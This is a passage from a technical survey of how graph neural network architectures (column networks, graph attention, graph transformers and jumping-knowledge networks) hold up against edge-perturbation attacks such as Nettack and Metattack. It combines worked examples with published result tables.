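DeepWalk did about as badly as the GCN, so a model does not have to average over neighbours to be vulnerable. Nettack's budget helps to explain this. If the attacker spends all of it on new links, a target with d links gets d + 2 more, and over half of the walks that leave it go through a false link. DeepWalk also has no features to fall back on. (Its clean score of 0.63 on PolBlogs is hard to explain. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, it misclassified only 5.3 per cent of the unlabelled blogs, so its apparent improvement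 to 0.91 under the influencer attack is probably not real.)

The next table shows error rates (%) on the unlabelled nodes under Metattack. The "random" column is for the random method that uses every node's true class.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Random, 10% of edges | Metattack, 5% | Metattack, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 16.6 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| Cora-ML, column network | 17.3 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
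| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 20.3 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 37.0 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.5 | 29.7 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| Citeseer, column network | 28.3 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 34.8 | 41.2 | 34.6 | 36.0 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 6.4 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| PolBlogs, column network | 7.6 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 5.3 | 12.9 | 59.0 | 60.7 |

The column network's performance again fell less than the GCN's, with a large difference on Cora-ML. Metattack's edges were optimised against a different model, and their effect on DeepWalk varied widely between datasets. On PolBlogs they left the model worse than guessing, but on Citeseer they had almost no effect, while nearly random changes raised DeepWalk's error rate by more than six points.

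### Protection or a poor fit?

The random edges help separate the two explanations because they aren't fitted to any model. If the separate path for a node's own state weakens the effect of bad neighbours in general, random edges should also harm the column network less than they harm the GCN.

On the citation graphs, the column network did not consistently withstand random edge changes better than the GCN. In the Nettack experiments, random edges lowered the column network's share of correctly classified targets by 0.32 on Cora and 0.24 on Citeseer, compared with 0.29 and 0.28 for the GCN. In the Metattack experiments, the two models had almost identical error rates on all three graphs after random changes to 5 per cent of the edges. The column network did clearly better mostly when the edges came from an attack on a linear GCN, as one would expect if that attack is merely less suited to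 the column network.

PolBlogs is a partial exception. Random edges to the targets left the column network at 0.56 and the GCN at 0.36. But the blogs have no features, so a blog's initial state contains no words that could indicate its class. The column network's advantage on this graph therefore probably didn't come from good information about the target itself.

The column network was not always the more robust of the two, either:

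- Nettack's influencer attack on PolBlogs lowered the column network's share of correct targets by 0.30 and the GCN's by only 0.07.
- When Zügner and Günnemann computed Metattack on a subgraph of Citeseer, the column network's error rate rose from 28.3 to 31.4 per cent, while the GCN's barely changed.
- In a version of Metattack that maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, changing 10 per cent of the edges in PolBlogs left the column network with an error rate of 32.9 per cent and the GCN with 28.7, though the margins of error overlap.

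The column network often did worse than the GCN, so its design does not protect it reliably. After Metattack changed 5 per cent of Citeseer's edges, the column network was also less accurate than a logistic regression that ignores the edges. It could in principle have learned to rely on each paper's own words and largely ignore the neighbours, but it did not learn this when trained on the poisoned graph.

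An attack built on a quite different model also fits this explanation. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, wanted to make fraudulent accounts look normal to a method called linearised belief propagation. This method gives each labelled account a positive score if it is fraudulent and a negative one if it is normal, and gives all other accounts zero. Each round then adds a fixed multiple w of the neighbours' scores to the starting score. With q for the starting scores and A for the adjacency matrix, the final scores are

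q + wAq + w²A²q + …

provided the sum converges. Each term passes the labels one step further along the edges. The linear GCN surrogate also adds up contributions along walks, but it starts from features and stops after two steps.

Wang and Gong report that their attack transferred to GCN, DeepWalk and several other methods. Nettack damaged GCN more than their attack did, but their attack did more damage to DeepWalk and similar embedding methods, and much more to methods related to belief propagation. Each attack worked best on models similar to the one it was optimised against, so a column network that resists Nettack may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for column networks.

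### How much a separate path can help

None of this means that separating a node's own data is useless. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove that it can reduce the harm from an edge change. They compare plain averaging with a layer that computes

α × own state + (1 − α) × neighbour mean

before it applies the learned weights. After the link to w, this gives v a value of 0.4α − 0.3. Plain averaging over v and its three neighbours corresponds to α = 1/4 and gives −0.2. At α = 0.5 the value is −0.1, and above 0.75 it is positive, so v keeps its class.

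The theorem covers graphs in which nodes of the same class are linked more often than by chance. If α is larger than the weight that plain averaging gives a node, one harmful edge change reduces the margin by strictly less than it would under plain averaging. Both layers have the same margin on the clean graph, so the smaller reduction doesn't come from shrinking all the scores.

But the proof assumes that every node's features identify its class exactly. A model could then classify every node correctly while ignoring the edges, which would make it immune to edge attacks. On real graphs, a node's own features are less reliable, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a larger α would reduce accuracy.

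Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments, but not on column networks. The most similar model they tested is GraphSAGE, whose layer has separate weights for the node and for the mean of its neighbours but no gate. They also tested two other models that keep a node's own features separate. APPNP makes a first prediction from each node's features, then repeatedly averages the predictions over the graph, mixing in a fixed share of the first prediction each time. GPR-GNN averages predictions over different numbers of steps, including zero, and adds up the results using learned weights.

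The table shows accuracy (%) on randomly chosen targets before and after Nettack poisoned the graph. For each target, Nettack could make at most as many edge changes as the target had links.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 → 18.3 | 72.8 → 20.6 | 85.0 → 5.6 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 → 21.7 | 67.8 → 24.4 | 85.6 → 13.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 → 36.7 | 70.6 → 31.7 | 84.4 → 33.3 |
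| APPNP | 72.2 → 58.3 | 68.3 → 56.1 | 86.7 → 79.4 |
| Perceptron without edges | 64.4 | 70.6 | 86.1 |

GraphSAGE did better than GCN on all three graphs, although on Citeseer the gap was about as large as the variation in GraphSAGE's results between sets of attacks. GPR-GNN improved on GCN by much less. A separate path therefore seems to matter less than how much weight the model gives it. GPR-GNN learns that weight from the data, and training may do little to make it large, whereas in APPNP the designer sets it. APPNP resisted the attack best, but without an attack it was over ten points less accurate than GCN on Cora. After the attack, all of these graph networks were less accurate than the perceptron, which an edge attack cannot affect.

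These results are ambiguous in the same way as those for column networks, because Nettack again optimised against a linear GCN. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues also computed certificates, as Geisler and colleagues did for the soft medoid. When the attacker could only add edges, the average number of added edges certified for correctly classified nodes on Cora was 0.17 for GCN, 0.34 for GraphSAGE and 0.95 for APPNP. On Citeseer, the figures were 0.24, 0.44 and 0.95.

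The certificates are the best evidence that the separate path itself gives some protection, since they don't depend on how well an attack fits the model. But for GraphSAGE they cover less than half an added edge on average. They also apply to the majority vote over randomly altered graphs, not to the original network, and they don't cover poisoning. A separate path seems to give little protection against feature attacks, since GraphSAGE did about as badly as the GCN in Finkelshtein and colleagues' single-node attacks on Cora.

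Nobody seems to have published robustness certificates for column networks or an adaptive attack, meaning one optimised against the column network itself. Later work on them has addressed other problems. *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks* (2019), for example, uses advice from human experts to improve training on sparse or noisy data. The evidence for their robustness therefore still comes mainly from attacks designed for a GCN, and the gate, which GraphSAGE lacks, remains largely untested.

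## Graph attention: whether learned weights suppress bad edges

A column network can learn how much a node's neighbours count as a group, but within the group they all count equally. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes. After the attacker links v to w, a GAT could therefore give w so little weight that the false link hardly matters. Researchers often use GAT as a baseline when they test defences.

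### The attention layer

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, define the layer with three formulas. For a node i and each neighbour j, where i counts as one of its own neighbours,

score(i, j) = LeakyReLU( a₁ · Whᵢ + a₂ · Whⱼ )

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all neighbours k)

new hᵢ = σ( sum of weight(i, j) × Whⱼ over all neighbours j )

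Here hᵢ is node i's current representation. Training sets the matrix W and the vectors a₁ and a₂, which are the same for every edge. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The second formula is a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. If all the scores are equal, the layer takes a plain average.

A layer can have several heads, each with its own W, a₁ and a₂. On Cora and Citeseer, the first layer has eight heads and joins their outputs end to end, while the second has one. When a final layer has several heads, as on PubMed, it averages their outputs.

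Unlike GCN's weights, GAT's depend only on features, so neighbours with few links get no extra weight for Nettack to exploit.

On the clean citation graphs, attention helped only a little. GAT was more accurate than a GCN with the same number of hidden features on Cora (83.0 against 81.4 per cent) and Citeseer (72.5 against 70.9), and equally accurate on PubMed (79.0). Veličković and colleagues also isolated the effect of attention on graphs of protein interactions in human tissues. Replacing the learned scores with a constant lowered the F1 score on unseen graphs from 0.973 to 0.934.

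### Three claims behind the hope

The case for GAT as a defence rests on three claims:

1. A harmful neighbour's features differ recognisably from those of the target and its other neighbours.
2. Training teaches the network to give such neighbours low scores.
3. Softmax turns a low score into a negligible weight.

The claim about softmax is the easiest to check, because it is a matter of arithmetic.

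### How low a bad neighbour must score

Suppose that W is 1, as in the five-node example so far, and that v, u1 and u2 get equal scores at v. If w gets weight α, the first layer gives v the value

(1 − α) × 0.2 + α × (−1.4) = 0.2 − 1.6α

This is positive only if α is below 0.125, half of the 0.25 that w gets under plain averaging. For that, w's score must be at least 0.85 below the others. The gap must be 1.54 with two neighbours like w, and 2.23 with four (Nettack's budget for v). Each doubling of the number of bad neighbours adds only 0.69 to the gap. A second layer makes the limit slightly stricter, because w is still strongly negative after the first. If w takes a plain average, its weight at v must stay below about 0.118 in both layers.

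LeakyReLU can make these gaps much harder to reach because it shrinks negative numbers fivefold. If the other scores are 0, w needs a score of −0.85, so its raw score has to be about −4.2. With four bad neighbours, the raw score has to be about −11.2. The network can avoid this by giving good neighbours positive raw scores. If theirs are 0.85 and w's is 0, LeakyReLU leaves the gap unchanged.

Softmax can suppress a bad neighbour only if the scores are right. If they are wrong, it can do more harm than an average. A head that gives higher scores to large positive values would give almost no weight to a new neighbour with the value −10, but nearly all the weight to one with the value +10. For any W and a₂, there is some direction in which a neighbour's features can grow without lowering its score. A single input of unlimited size can therefore move the layer's output arbitrarily far, so GAT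 has the same breakdown point as GCN, 1/(n + 1).

### One ranking for every node

In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) identified a less obvious defect in the layer. The target's features enter the score only through a₁ · Whᵢ, which is the same for all its neighbours. The neighbours' ranking therefore depends only on a₂ · Whⱼ, and neither LeakyReLU nor softmax changes it. If a head ranks w below u1 at v, it ranks w below u1 at every other node too. The target's features can only make the weights more or less even, by moving the raw scores into or out of the range that LeakyReLU shrinks.

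Brody and colleagues call this static attention. Their remedy, GATv2, applies the vector after the nonlinearity instead of before it:

score(i, j) = a · LeakyReLU( W [hᵢ, hⱼ] )

where [hᵢ, hⱼ] is the two representations joined end to end. They prove that such a layer can rank the neighbours differently for each target. It can, for instance, compute a score of −0.8 × |hᵢ − hⱼ|, which penalises any neighbour that differs from the target, much as the soft medoid penalises an outlier.

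The next table compares the options on the false link between v and w, which affects both nodes. Each row describes one layer with hand-picked parameters, and the GAT heads use a₁ = 0.

| Scoring rule | w's weight at v | New value of v | v's weight at w | New value of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores (plain average) | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.33 | −0.90 |
| GAT head with a₂ = 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.62 |
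| GAT head with a₂ = −2 | 0.86 | −1.17 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| GATv2, difference score | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | −1.20 |

The head with a₂ = 2 protects v, but only because it gives more weight to positive values at every node. At w, it gives more than half the weight to the false neighbour. The head with a₂ = −2 does the reverse and leaves v far worse off than an average would. Adding heads doesn't solve the problem, since averaging these two gives v a value of about −0.57. The difference score gives the false link little weight at both nodes.

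An attacker can also exploit static attention by finding the node with the highest a₂ · Whⱼ in the graph for a given head. In that head, any target the attacker connects to this node gives it at least as much weight as any other neighbour, and so at least as much as plain averaging would. If the node and the target belong to different classes, the attention layer amplifies the false edge. Several heads make this attack harder, because a node that ranks high in one may rank low in others.

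To test whether the difference matters, Brody and colleagues used a task in which each node has to pick out the one neighbour that matches it. A one-head GAT could not even fit the training data, while a one-head GATv2 solved the task completely. They also added random edges to two large graphs before training, one of computer-science papers and one that links papers, authors and institutions. All the models lost accuracy as the share of false edges grew, but GATv2 lost less than GAT. Brody and colleagues suggest that GATv2 can tell false edges from real ones, which GAT can't do because it scores the two ends of an edge separately.

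These edges were random, so the experiment doesn't show how well GATv2 would handle edges chosen by an attacker. An attacker who knows the scoring function can look for neighbours that score well under it, and there may be more of these when the function is more flexible.

### Whether bad neighbours are recognisable

Attackers often connect nodes with very different features. Wu and colleagues found this tendency in Nettack, and Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, found it in Metattack. The Jaccard filter looks for such edges by checking whether two linked papers share any words. The original GAT can't make use of this comparison, because its ranking of the neighbours doesn't depend on the target node.

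An attacker can avoid conspicuous neighbours, as the weak attack of Gosch and colleagues did by choosing neighbours that resembled the target, but each link then tends to do less damage. If the attacker could use only nodes with the value −0.3, one new link would lower v's first-layer average to 0.075, and making it negative would take three links, compared with one link to w. An inconspicuous neighbour can still be damaging, because real papers have over a thousand features and a neighbour can resemble the target in most of them while differing in those that matter for the class. The attacks on similarity-based defences joined nodes with very similar features, which suggests that such neighbours exist.

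In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) worked out how informative the features must be for attention to separate good edges from bad. They used the contextual stochastic block model, the kind of two-class artificial graph on which Gosch and colleagues also measured changes in the true class. A bad edge here is one that joins nodes from different classes.

If the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, grows faster than √(log n) for n nodes, an attention function exists that perfectly separates edges within classes from edges between them, with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. When edges within classes are more common, the layer then gives nearly equal weights to all neighbours in the target's class and almost no weight to the others. This function has the form of a GATv2 score, with terms for the sum and the difference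 of the two nodes' features.

However, Fountoulakis and colleagues also show that in this case a linear classifier that ignores the edges classifies every node correctly, so attention is guaranteed to filter the edges only where the graph isn't needed.

With less informative features, no function can separate the edges perfectly. Let κ be half the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, and let Φ(κ) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. Even the rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall accepts at least this share of the edges between classes:

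2 × (1 − Φ(κ))²

The minimum is 32 per cent when the averages are 0.5 standard deviations apart, 19 per cent at 1, 5 per cent at 2, and below one in 10,000 at 5. On the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues, the edges contributed most when the averages were close together, which is also when attention misjudges the most edges.

For the original GAT, Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that if the distance is at most a fixed number of standard deviations and the learned parameters are bounded, then at nearly all nodes, at least nine in ten neighbours from each class get a weight of the same order as 1 divided by the number of neighbours. They conclude that GAT then behaves like plain averaging. This slightly overstates the result, because "of the same order" allows for a constant factor, and in the five-node example halving w's weight was enough to keep v correctly classified.

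They also consider an ideal attention layer, for which a separate source identifies the edges that join different classes. If the features are weak enough, even this layer misclassifies some nodes, because the average over a node's same-class neighbours is still noisy.

A more hopeful result is that, for any graph and features, some attention function can make each node give itself much more weight than its neighbours, and so do at least as well as the best linear classifier of the features. When links between classes are nearly as common as links within them, this makes attention strictly better than plain averaging. Under an edge attack, a network could therefore fall back on each node's own data. But a single head of the original GAT can't do this for every node, because if v gave itself more weight than it gave u1, then u1 would also give v more weight than it gave itself.

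The theory assumes that bad edges are random rather than chosen by an attacker. It also assumes that the average number of links per node grows at least as fast as (log n)², where n is the number of nodes. For a graph the size of Cora, (log n)² is about 60, but Cora's papers average about four links. Fountoulakis and colleagues think this density condition is mainly a product of their method of proof.

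### What training teaches

Training may not find good attention weights, even though they exist. In an evasion attack, the network is trained on the clean graph, which contains no edges added by an attacker. About a fifth of Cora's edges connect papers in different classes, but those are mostly real citations between related papers. An edge between two papers with nothing in common is unlike most of the training edges, and nothing in training ensures that it gets a low score.

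The network also has few examples to learn from. In the usual setting on Cora, only 140 papers have labels, and the loss of a two-layer network depends only on edges close to those papers. GAT's small gain over GCN on the clean citation graphs suggests that accurate weights were not very important for the training task. Brody and colleagues report a comment by Veličković that GAT was designed for datasets such as Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, where the same nodes may be important to all their neighbours.

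At each step of GAT's training, Veličković and colleagues set a random 60 per cent of the attention weights to zero, so every node uses a different sample of its neighbours. This dropout prepares the network for missing neighbours but not for false ones, because it never adds any. An attacker does more damage by adding false neighbours than by removing real ones.

In a poisoning attack, the false edges are in the training graph, so the network could learn to discount them. But Metattack chooses edges that make training produce a less accurate model, at least when that model is its linear surrogate.

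### GCN and GAT under Metattack

Jin and colleagues trained GCN and GAT on graphs altered by Metattack, with 10 per cent of the nodes labelled. The table gives test accuracy (%) averaged over ten runs, with GCN first and GAT second.

| Edges changed | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 / 84.0 | 72.0 / 73.3 | 95.7 / 95.4 | 87.2 / 83.7 |
| 5% | 76.6 / 80.4 | 70.9 / 72.9 | 73.1 / 83.7 | 83.1 / 78.0 |
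| 10% | 70.4 / 75.6 | 67.6 / 70.6 | 70.7 / 76.3 | 81.2 / 74.9 |
| 15% | 65.1 / 69.8 | 64.5 / 69.0 | 65.0 / 68.8 | 78.7 / 71.1 |
| 20% | 59.6 / 59.9 | 62.0 / 61.0 | 51.3 / 51.5 | 77.4 / 68.2 |
| 25% | 47.5 / 54.8 | 56.9 / 61.9 | 49.2 / 51.2 | 75.5 / 65.4 |

GAT lost less accuracy than GCN on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs when up to 15 per cent of the edges were changed. With 5 per cent of Cora's edges changed, GCN lost about seven points and GAT about three and a half. At 20 per cent, the two were roughly level on all three graphs. On PubMed, GAT was less accurate to begin with and lost more accuracy, falling 18.3 points at the highest rate of change compared with 11.7 for GCN.

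GAT's lead on the first three graphs is weak evidence that attention filters edges. Metattack optimises against a linear GCN, so its edges may do less damage to GAT, as with column networks. GAT also lacks GCN's degree weights, which could explain part of the difference even if its attention weights were all equal. A version with constant attention, like the one Veličković and colleagues tried on protein graphs, would have separated these effects.

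GAT's lead was largest on PolBlogs, at more than ten points with 5 per cent of the edges changed. This lead is especially hard to attribute to recognising strange content, because the blogs have no features. Jin and colleagues gave each blog a unique marker instead, so GAT can learn a separate score for each one but has no words from which to tell that a new neighbour is out of place.

The PubMed result is stronger evidence, because GAT did worse than GCN even though the attack was designed for a model more like GCN. But some of the gap may come from GAT's settings. Jin and colleagues used the defaults from the original code, which Veličković and colleagues had chosen for training on a few dozen to a few hundred labelled papers, while the PubMed training set here had almost 2,000.

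Comparing GAT with a network that ignores the edges is another way to test the filtering argument. Jin and colleagues removed the graph from GCN, so that it used only each node's own features, and its accuracy was 62.1 per cent on Cora, 63.8 on Citeseer, 51.8 on PolBlogs and 84.1 on PubMed. With 25 per cent of the edges changed, GAT was below all four figures, and on Cora and Citeseer it was already below them at 20 per cent. On PubMed it was slightly below even without an attack. If GAT had learned to discount the false edges, or to give each node's own features most of the weight, it should have done at least about as well as the network without edges.

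### Ordinary edges between classes

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares GCN and GAT trained on seven graphs, including four in which most edges join nodes of different classes. The table shows both models' accuracy (%) on the unattacked graphs.

| Graph | Edges within a class | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 87.3 | 87.6 |
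| PubMed | 80% | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Citeseer | 74% | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Penn94 | 47% | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Chameleon | 23% | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| Squirrel | 22% | 50.7 | 61.9 |
| Film | 22% | 29.1 | 28.9 |

On the three citation graphs, the models differed by about a point at most. GAT was far ahead on Squirrel and clearly ahead on Chameleon, both networks of linked Wikipedia pages. This fits the idea that a model learns useful weights when its training graph has many edges between classes. But if that were the explanation, GAT should also have had a gain on Film, a network of actors, and it had none.

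Yang and colleagues also tested GCN and GAT against Metattack and a gradient-based attack, each changing 5 per cent of the edges, and on Citeseer and Chameleon with random edges added. They were mainly studying a form of training that adds small disturbances to the hidden representations, features, weights or edges. This training made both models more accurate on graphs with up to 30 per cent random edges. Attention had therefore not removed all the harm from random edges. However, the training also helped GAT on clean graphs, so only part of the gain may have come from handling false edges better.

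### Attention over the whole graph

A graph transformer lets every node give weight to every other node, linked or not. In its simplest form, the weights depend only on the nodes' features, so changing edges can't affect the model, but the model can't learn from edges either. Designers therefore add information about the graph in other ways, and an attacker can alter each kind of added information by changing the graph.

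Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, studied five designs:

- Graphormer adds a learned vector to each node's features according to its degree, and adjusts each attention score according to the shortest distance between the two nodes.
- SAN describes each node's position with eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, and scores linked and unlinked pairs separately.
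- GRIT uses the probabilities of random walks between nodes.
- GPS combines such eigenvectors with an ordinary layer that passes information between neighbours, and adds attention over all nodes.
- Polynormer applies GAT's local attention first and global attention afterwards.

One edge can affect many pairs of nodes through these routes. In the five-node example, no path connects v, u1 and u2 with w and x. After the attacker links v to w, all six pairs between the two groups have a finite distance, from 1 for v and w to 3 for u1 and x. In Graphormer, the new edge changes the attention scores for those six pairs and the degree vectors of v and w. In a GCN layer, it would add only one connection and change some of the degree weights.

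Gradient-based attacks don't work on these models directly, because a gradient describes the effect of making an edge slightly stronger or weaker. Graphormer has one vector for degree 2 and another for degree 3, but none for degree 2.3. Foth and colleagues therefore use a smooth version of the model, which gives the same output as the original when every edge is either fully present or absent. For degree 2.3, it mixes 70 per cent of the vector for degree 2 with 30 per cent of the vector for degree 3. When it computes distances, an edge with probability 0.1 has length 10, so an unlikely edge hardly shortens any path. The attacker optimises on the smooth version, then tests adding or removing whole edges on the real model.

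They built these attacks for the models under test, so any robustness they found is less likely to be due to a poorly matched attack than GAT's robustness to Metattack was. They kept the models' weights fixed. One task was to classify nodes in graphs that were not part of the training data, which rules out the memorising that can inflate scores in a transductive test. The other tasks were to classify whole graphs, including two sets that trace how news stories spread.

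Several of the transformers were extremely fragile, sometimes more so than networks that pass information only between neighbours. On the two news datasets, where the attacker could add nodes, changing 2 per cent of the edges was enough to halve a model's accuracy.

Foth and colleagues then trained the models on graphs containing false edges from the same attacks. This made the models substantially more robust, and the transformers could gain significantly more than simpler graph networks did. Flexible attention weights can evidently learn to resist false edges, but in these experiments they did so only when the training data included attacks.

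## Jumping-knowledge networks: whether combining layers helps

The jumping-knowledge network (JK-Net) of Xu and colleagues changes how far away a node collects information from, whereas attention changes how much each neighbour counts. JK-Net stacks ordinary aggregating layers, keeps the output of each one, and combines them all in a final layer. Xu and colleagues designed it to make deep graph networks more accurate, not to resist attacks, but it might also resist them, because a false edge several steps from a node affects only the later layers' outputs for that node and leaves the earlier outputs unchanged.

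### Why a deep GCN blurs nodes together

Although a deeper network can draw on more of the graph, GCNs usually work best with two or three layers. The random-walk account of influence explains why. A node's output after many layers depends on where a long random walk from it would end, and the longer the walk, the less its end point depends on its start. In the clean five-node example, a long walk from v, u1 or u2 ends at v with probability 3/7 and at u1 and u2 with probability 2/7 each. The outputs of all three nodes therefore approach the same value, 0.186, as layers are added.

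How fast this happens depends on the part of the graph. In a densely connected core, the number of steps before a random walk is almost equally likely to be at any node grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes. In a sparse, tree-like region, the walk takes far longer. No single depth suits every node. In real citation data, Xu and colleagues show papers that a two-layer GCN misclassifies and a three- or four-layer GCN gets right, and others for which the reverse is true.

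Blurring also spreads the damage from a false edge. The table shows each node's value after the attacker links v to w.

| Node | Feature | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.188 | −0.261 |
| u1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.025 | −0.106 |
| u2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.094 |
| w | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.833 | −0.724 |
| x | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.15 | −0.992 |

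After three layers, one false edge has moved all three class A nodes to class B. With more layers, all five nodes approach −0.43.

### Three ways to combine the layers

Xu and colleagues tried three rules for the final step:

- Concatenation joins the outputs of all layers end to end, and a learned matrix then weights them. The matrix is the same for every node, so the network can't favour short distances at one node and long distances at another.
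- The maximum takes the largest value that any layer produced, separately for each hidden feature. It has nothing to train, and it can pick different layers at different nodes.
- LSTM-attention uses an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, to process a node's outputs in layer order, both forwards and backwards. From the result it computes a score for each layer, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, which also differ between nodes.

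Column networks can also keep a node's earlier state, but they apply their gates at each layer. If node v's gate stays nearly closed in one layer, all of v's neighbours take in that old state in the next. A JK-Net combines v's layers after the last round of aggregation, so the combination used for v has no effect on any other node.

On clean citation graphs, the gains from combining layers were small. The best JK-Net on Cora used the maximum over six layers and reached 89.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.2 for a two-layer GCN. On Citeseer, the best used concatenation and reached 78.3 per cent, compared with 77.3. These are averages over three random splits, with standard deviations at most half the gain on Cora but about as large as the gain on Citeseer. LSTM-attention did worse than GCN on both graphs, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it is too complex for such small datasets. On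 the larger protein graphs, LSTM-attention raised GraphSAGE's F1 score from 0.690 to 0.818.

### Does the combination include the node's own features?

Whether the combination includes a node's own features matters a lot under an edge attack, because changing edges cannot alter those features. Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about including them. Their definition combines only layers 1 to k, each of which has already averaged over neighbours. But in their tests on Cora and Citeseer, they also included "the first linear-transformed representation", which presumably means the features multiplied by a learned matrix before any averaging. That would explain how their best model on Citeseer could have just one layer and still have something to combine.

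An edge attack can therefore affect every part of a JK-Net built from the definition, but not every part of one built like those in the Cora and Citeseer tests.

### Short and long walks together

Under the equal-probability assumption, a GCN with k layers passes on influence according to a walk of exactly k steps. Xu and colleagues prove that a JK-Net with the maximum passes it on according to a mixture of walks. The expected influence of node i on node j is proportional to

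c₁[M]ⱼᵢ + c₂[M²]ⱼᵢ + … + c_k[M^k]ⱼᵢ

with an extra term for i = j if the combination includes the node's own features. The coefficient c₁ depends on the share of node j's hidden features for which the maximum picked layer 1, and so on. The assumption is harder to accept here than for a GCN, because the maximum favours units with high outputs, and those are the units whose ReLUs are active.

Mixing in short walks reduces the influence of distant nodes. Suppose a two-layer JK-Net gives both layers equal weight on the clean five-node graph. Node u2 is two steps from u1, so it has no influence on u1 in the first layer, and its overall influence is 0.083, compared with 0.167 in a two-layer GCN. To move u1 to class B, an attacker would have to lower u2's feature by 1.95 instead of 1.05.

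For direct neighbours, the effect is reversed. The influence of u1 on v rises from 0.278 to 0.306, and the drop in u1's feature needed to flip v falls from 0.66 to 0.63. A JK-Net gives some protection against distant changes but can be slightly more sensitive to changes in direct neighbours.

### One false edge in a JK-Net

The link from v to w is a direct attack on v and an influencer attack on u1, so it tests both cases. For u1, combining layers works. The false edge hasn't reached u1 after one layer, where its value is still 0.15, whereas a two-layer GCN ends at −0.025 and misclassifies it. The maximum of the two layers is 0.15 and their average is about 0.06, so either rule keeps u1 in class A. (With GCN's degree weights, the first layer would change a little at u1 too, because the new link raises v's degree.)

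Combining layers fails for v. Its value is −0.2 after one layer and about −0.19 after two, so their maximum and any mixture of them with positive weights are also negative. An edge added to the target affects the output of every layer, including the first.

If the maximum also included v's own feature of 0.1, v would stay in class A, because the maximum of 0.1, −0.2 and −0.19 is 0.1. A weighted average could also keep v in class A, but only if v's own feature got about two-thirds of the weight.

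But the maximum classifies v correctly only because class A happens to have the positive sign. If every sign were reversed, v would belong to class B with a feature of −0.1, and the maximum of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.19 would put it in class A. A real network has many hidden features, some counting towards one class and some towards another. Suppose, with the original signs, that one unit records how far v's value is above zero and another how far it is below. The maximum keeps the strongest evidence from any layer, whether it is true or false. Over v's own feature and both layers, it is 0.1 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second, so the network wrongly puts v in class B.

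LSTM-attention could in principle give v's own feature most of the weight, but it computes the weights from outputs that the false edge has already altered. The column network's gate has the same problem. One formal advantage of LSTM-attention is that its combined output is a weighted average of LSTM values between −1 and 1, so even a neighbour with an unlimited feature value can't shift it arbitrarily far. As with the soft medoid, v's prediction can still be wrong, because a small shift is enough to change it.

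### Five architectures under Nettack

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, attacked five architectures with and without their defence. One was JK-Net, though they don't specify how it combined layers. Another was GraphSAINT, which trains on samples of the graph. All five had two layers, so depth can't explain the differences between them.

Nettack changed the target's own edges before training (a direct poisoning attack), with a budget equal to the target's degree. One target, a paper on internet technology, had four citation links, and Nettack added four false links between it and papers on artificial intelligence. A GIN trained on the altered graph then classified the paper as artificial intelligence.

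The table shows the share of targets that each undefended model classified correctly after the attack, except in the second column, which gives the accuracy on clean data for OGBN-Arxiv. Zhang and Zitnik used a version of this dataset with 31,971 papers. The last column is for a graph of human proteins, where the task is to predict related diseases.

| Model | Arxiv, no attack | Arxiv | Cora | Citeseer | Proteins |
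|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.667 | 0.235 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.215 |
| GAT | 0.669 | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.205 |
| GIN | 0.661 | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.245 |
| JK-Net | 0.678 | 0.335 | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.220 |
| GraphSAINT | 0.683 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.205 |

JK-Net did better than GCN on all four graphs and had the highest score on two, but it still misclassified about two-thirds or more of the targets. The true losses were larger than the Arxiv columns suggest, because the clean figure covers ordinary test papers, whereas Zhang and Zitnik chose targets that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

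The differences between models come from a small number of nodes. Each run had 40 targets, and Zhang and Zitnik averaged the results over five runs. JK-Net's lead of 0.10 over GCN on Arxiv is therefore an average of four targets per run, and its lead over GIN is less than one target.

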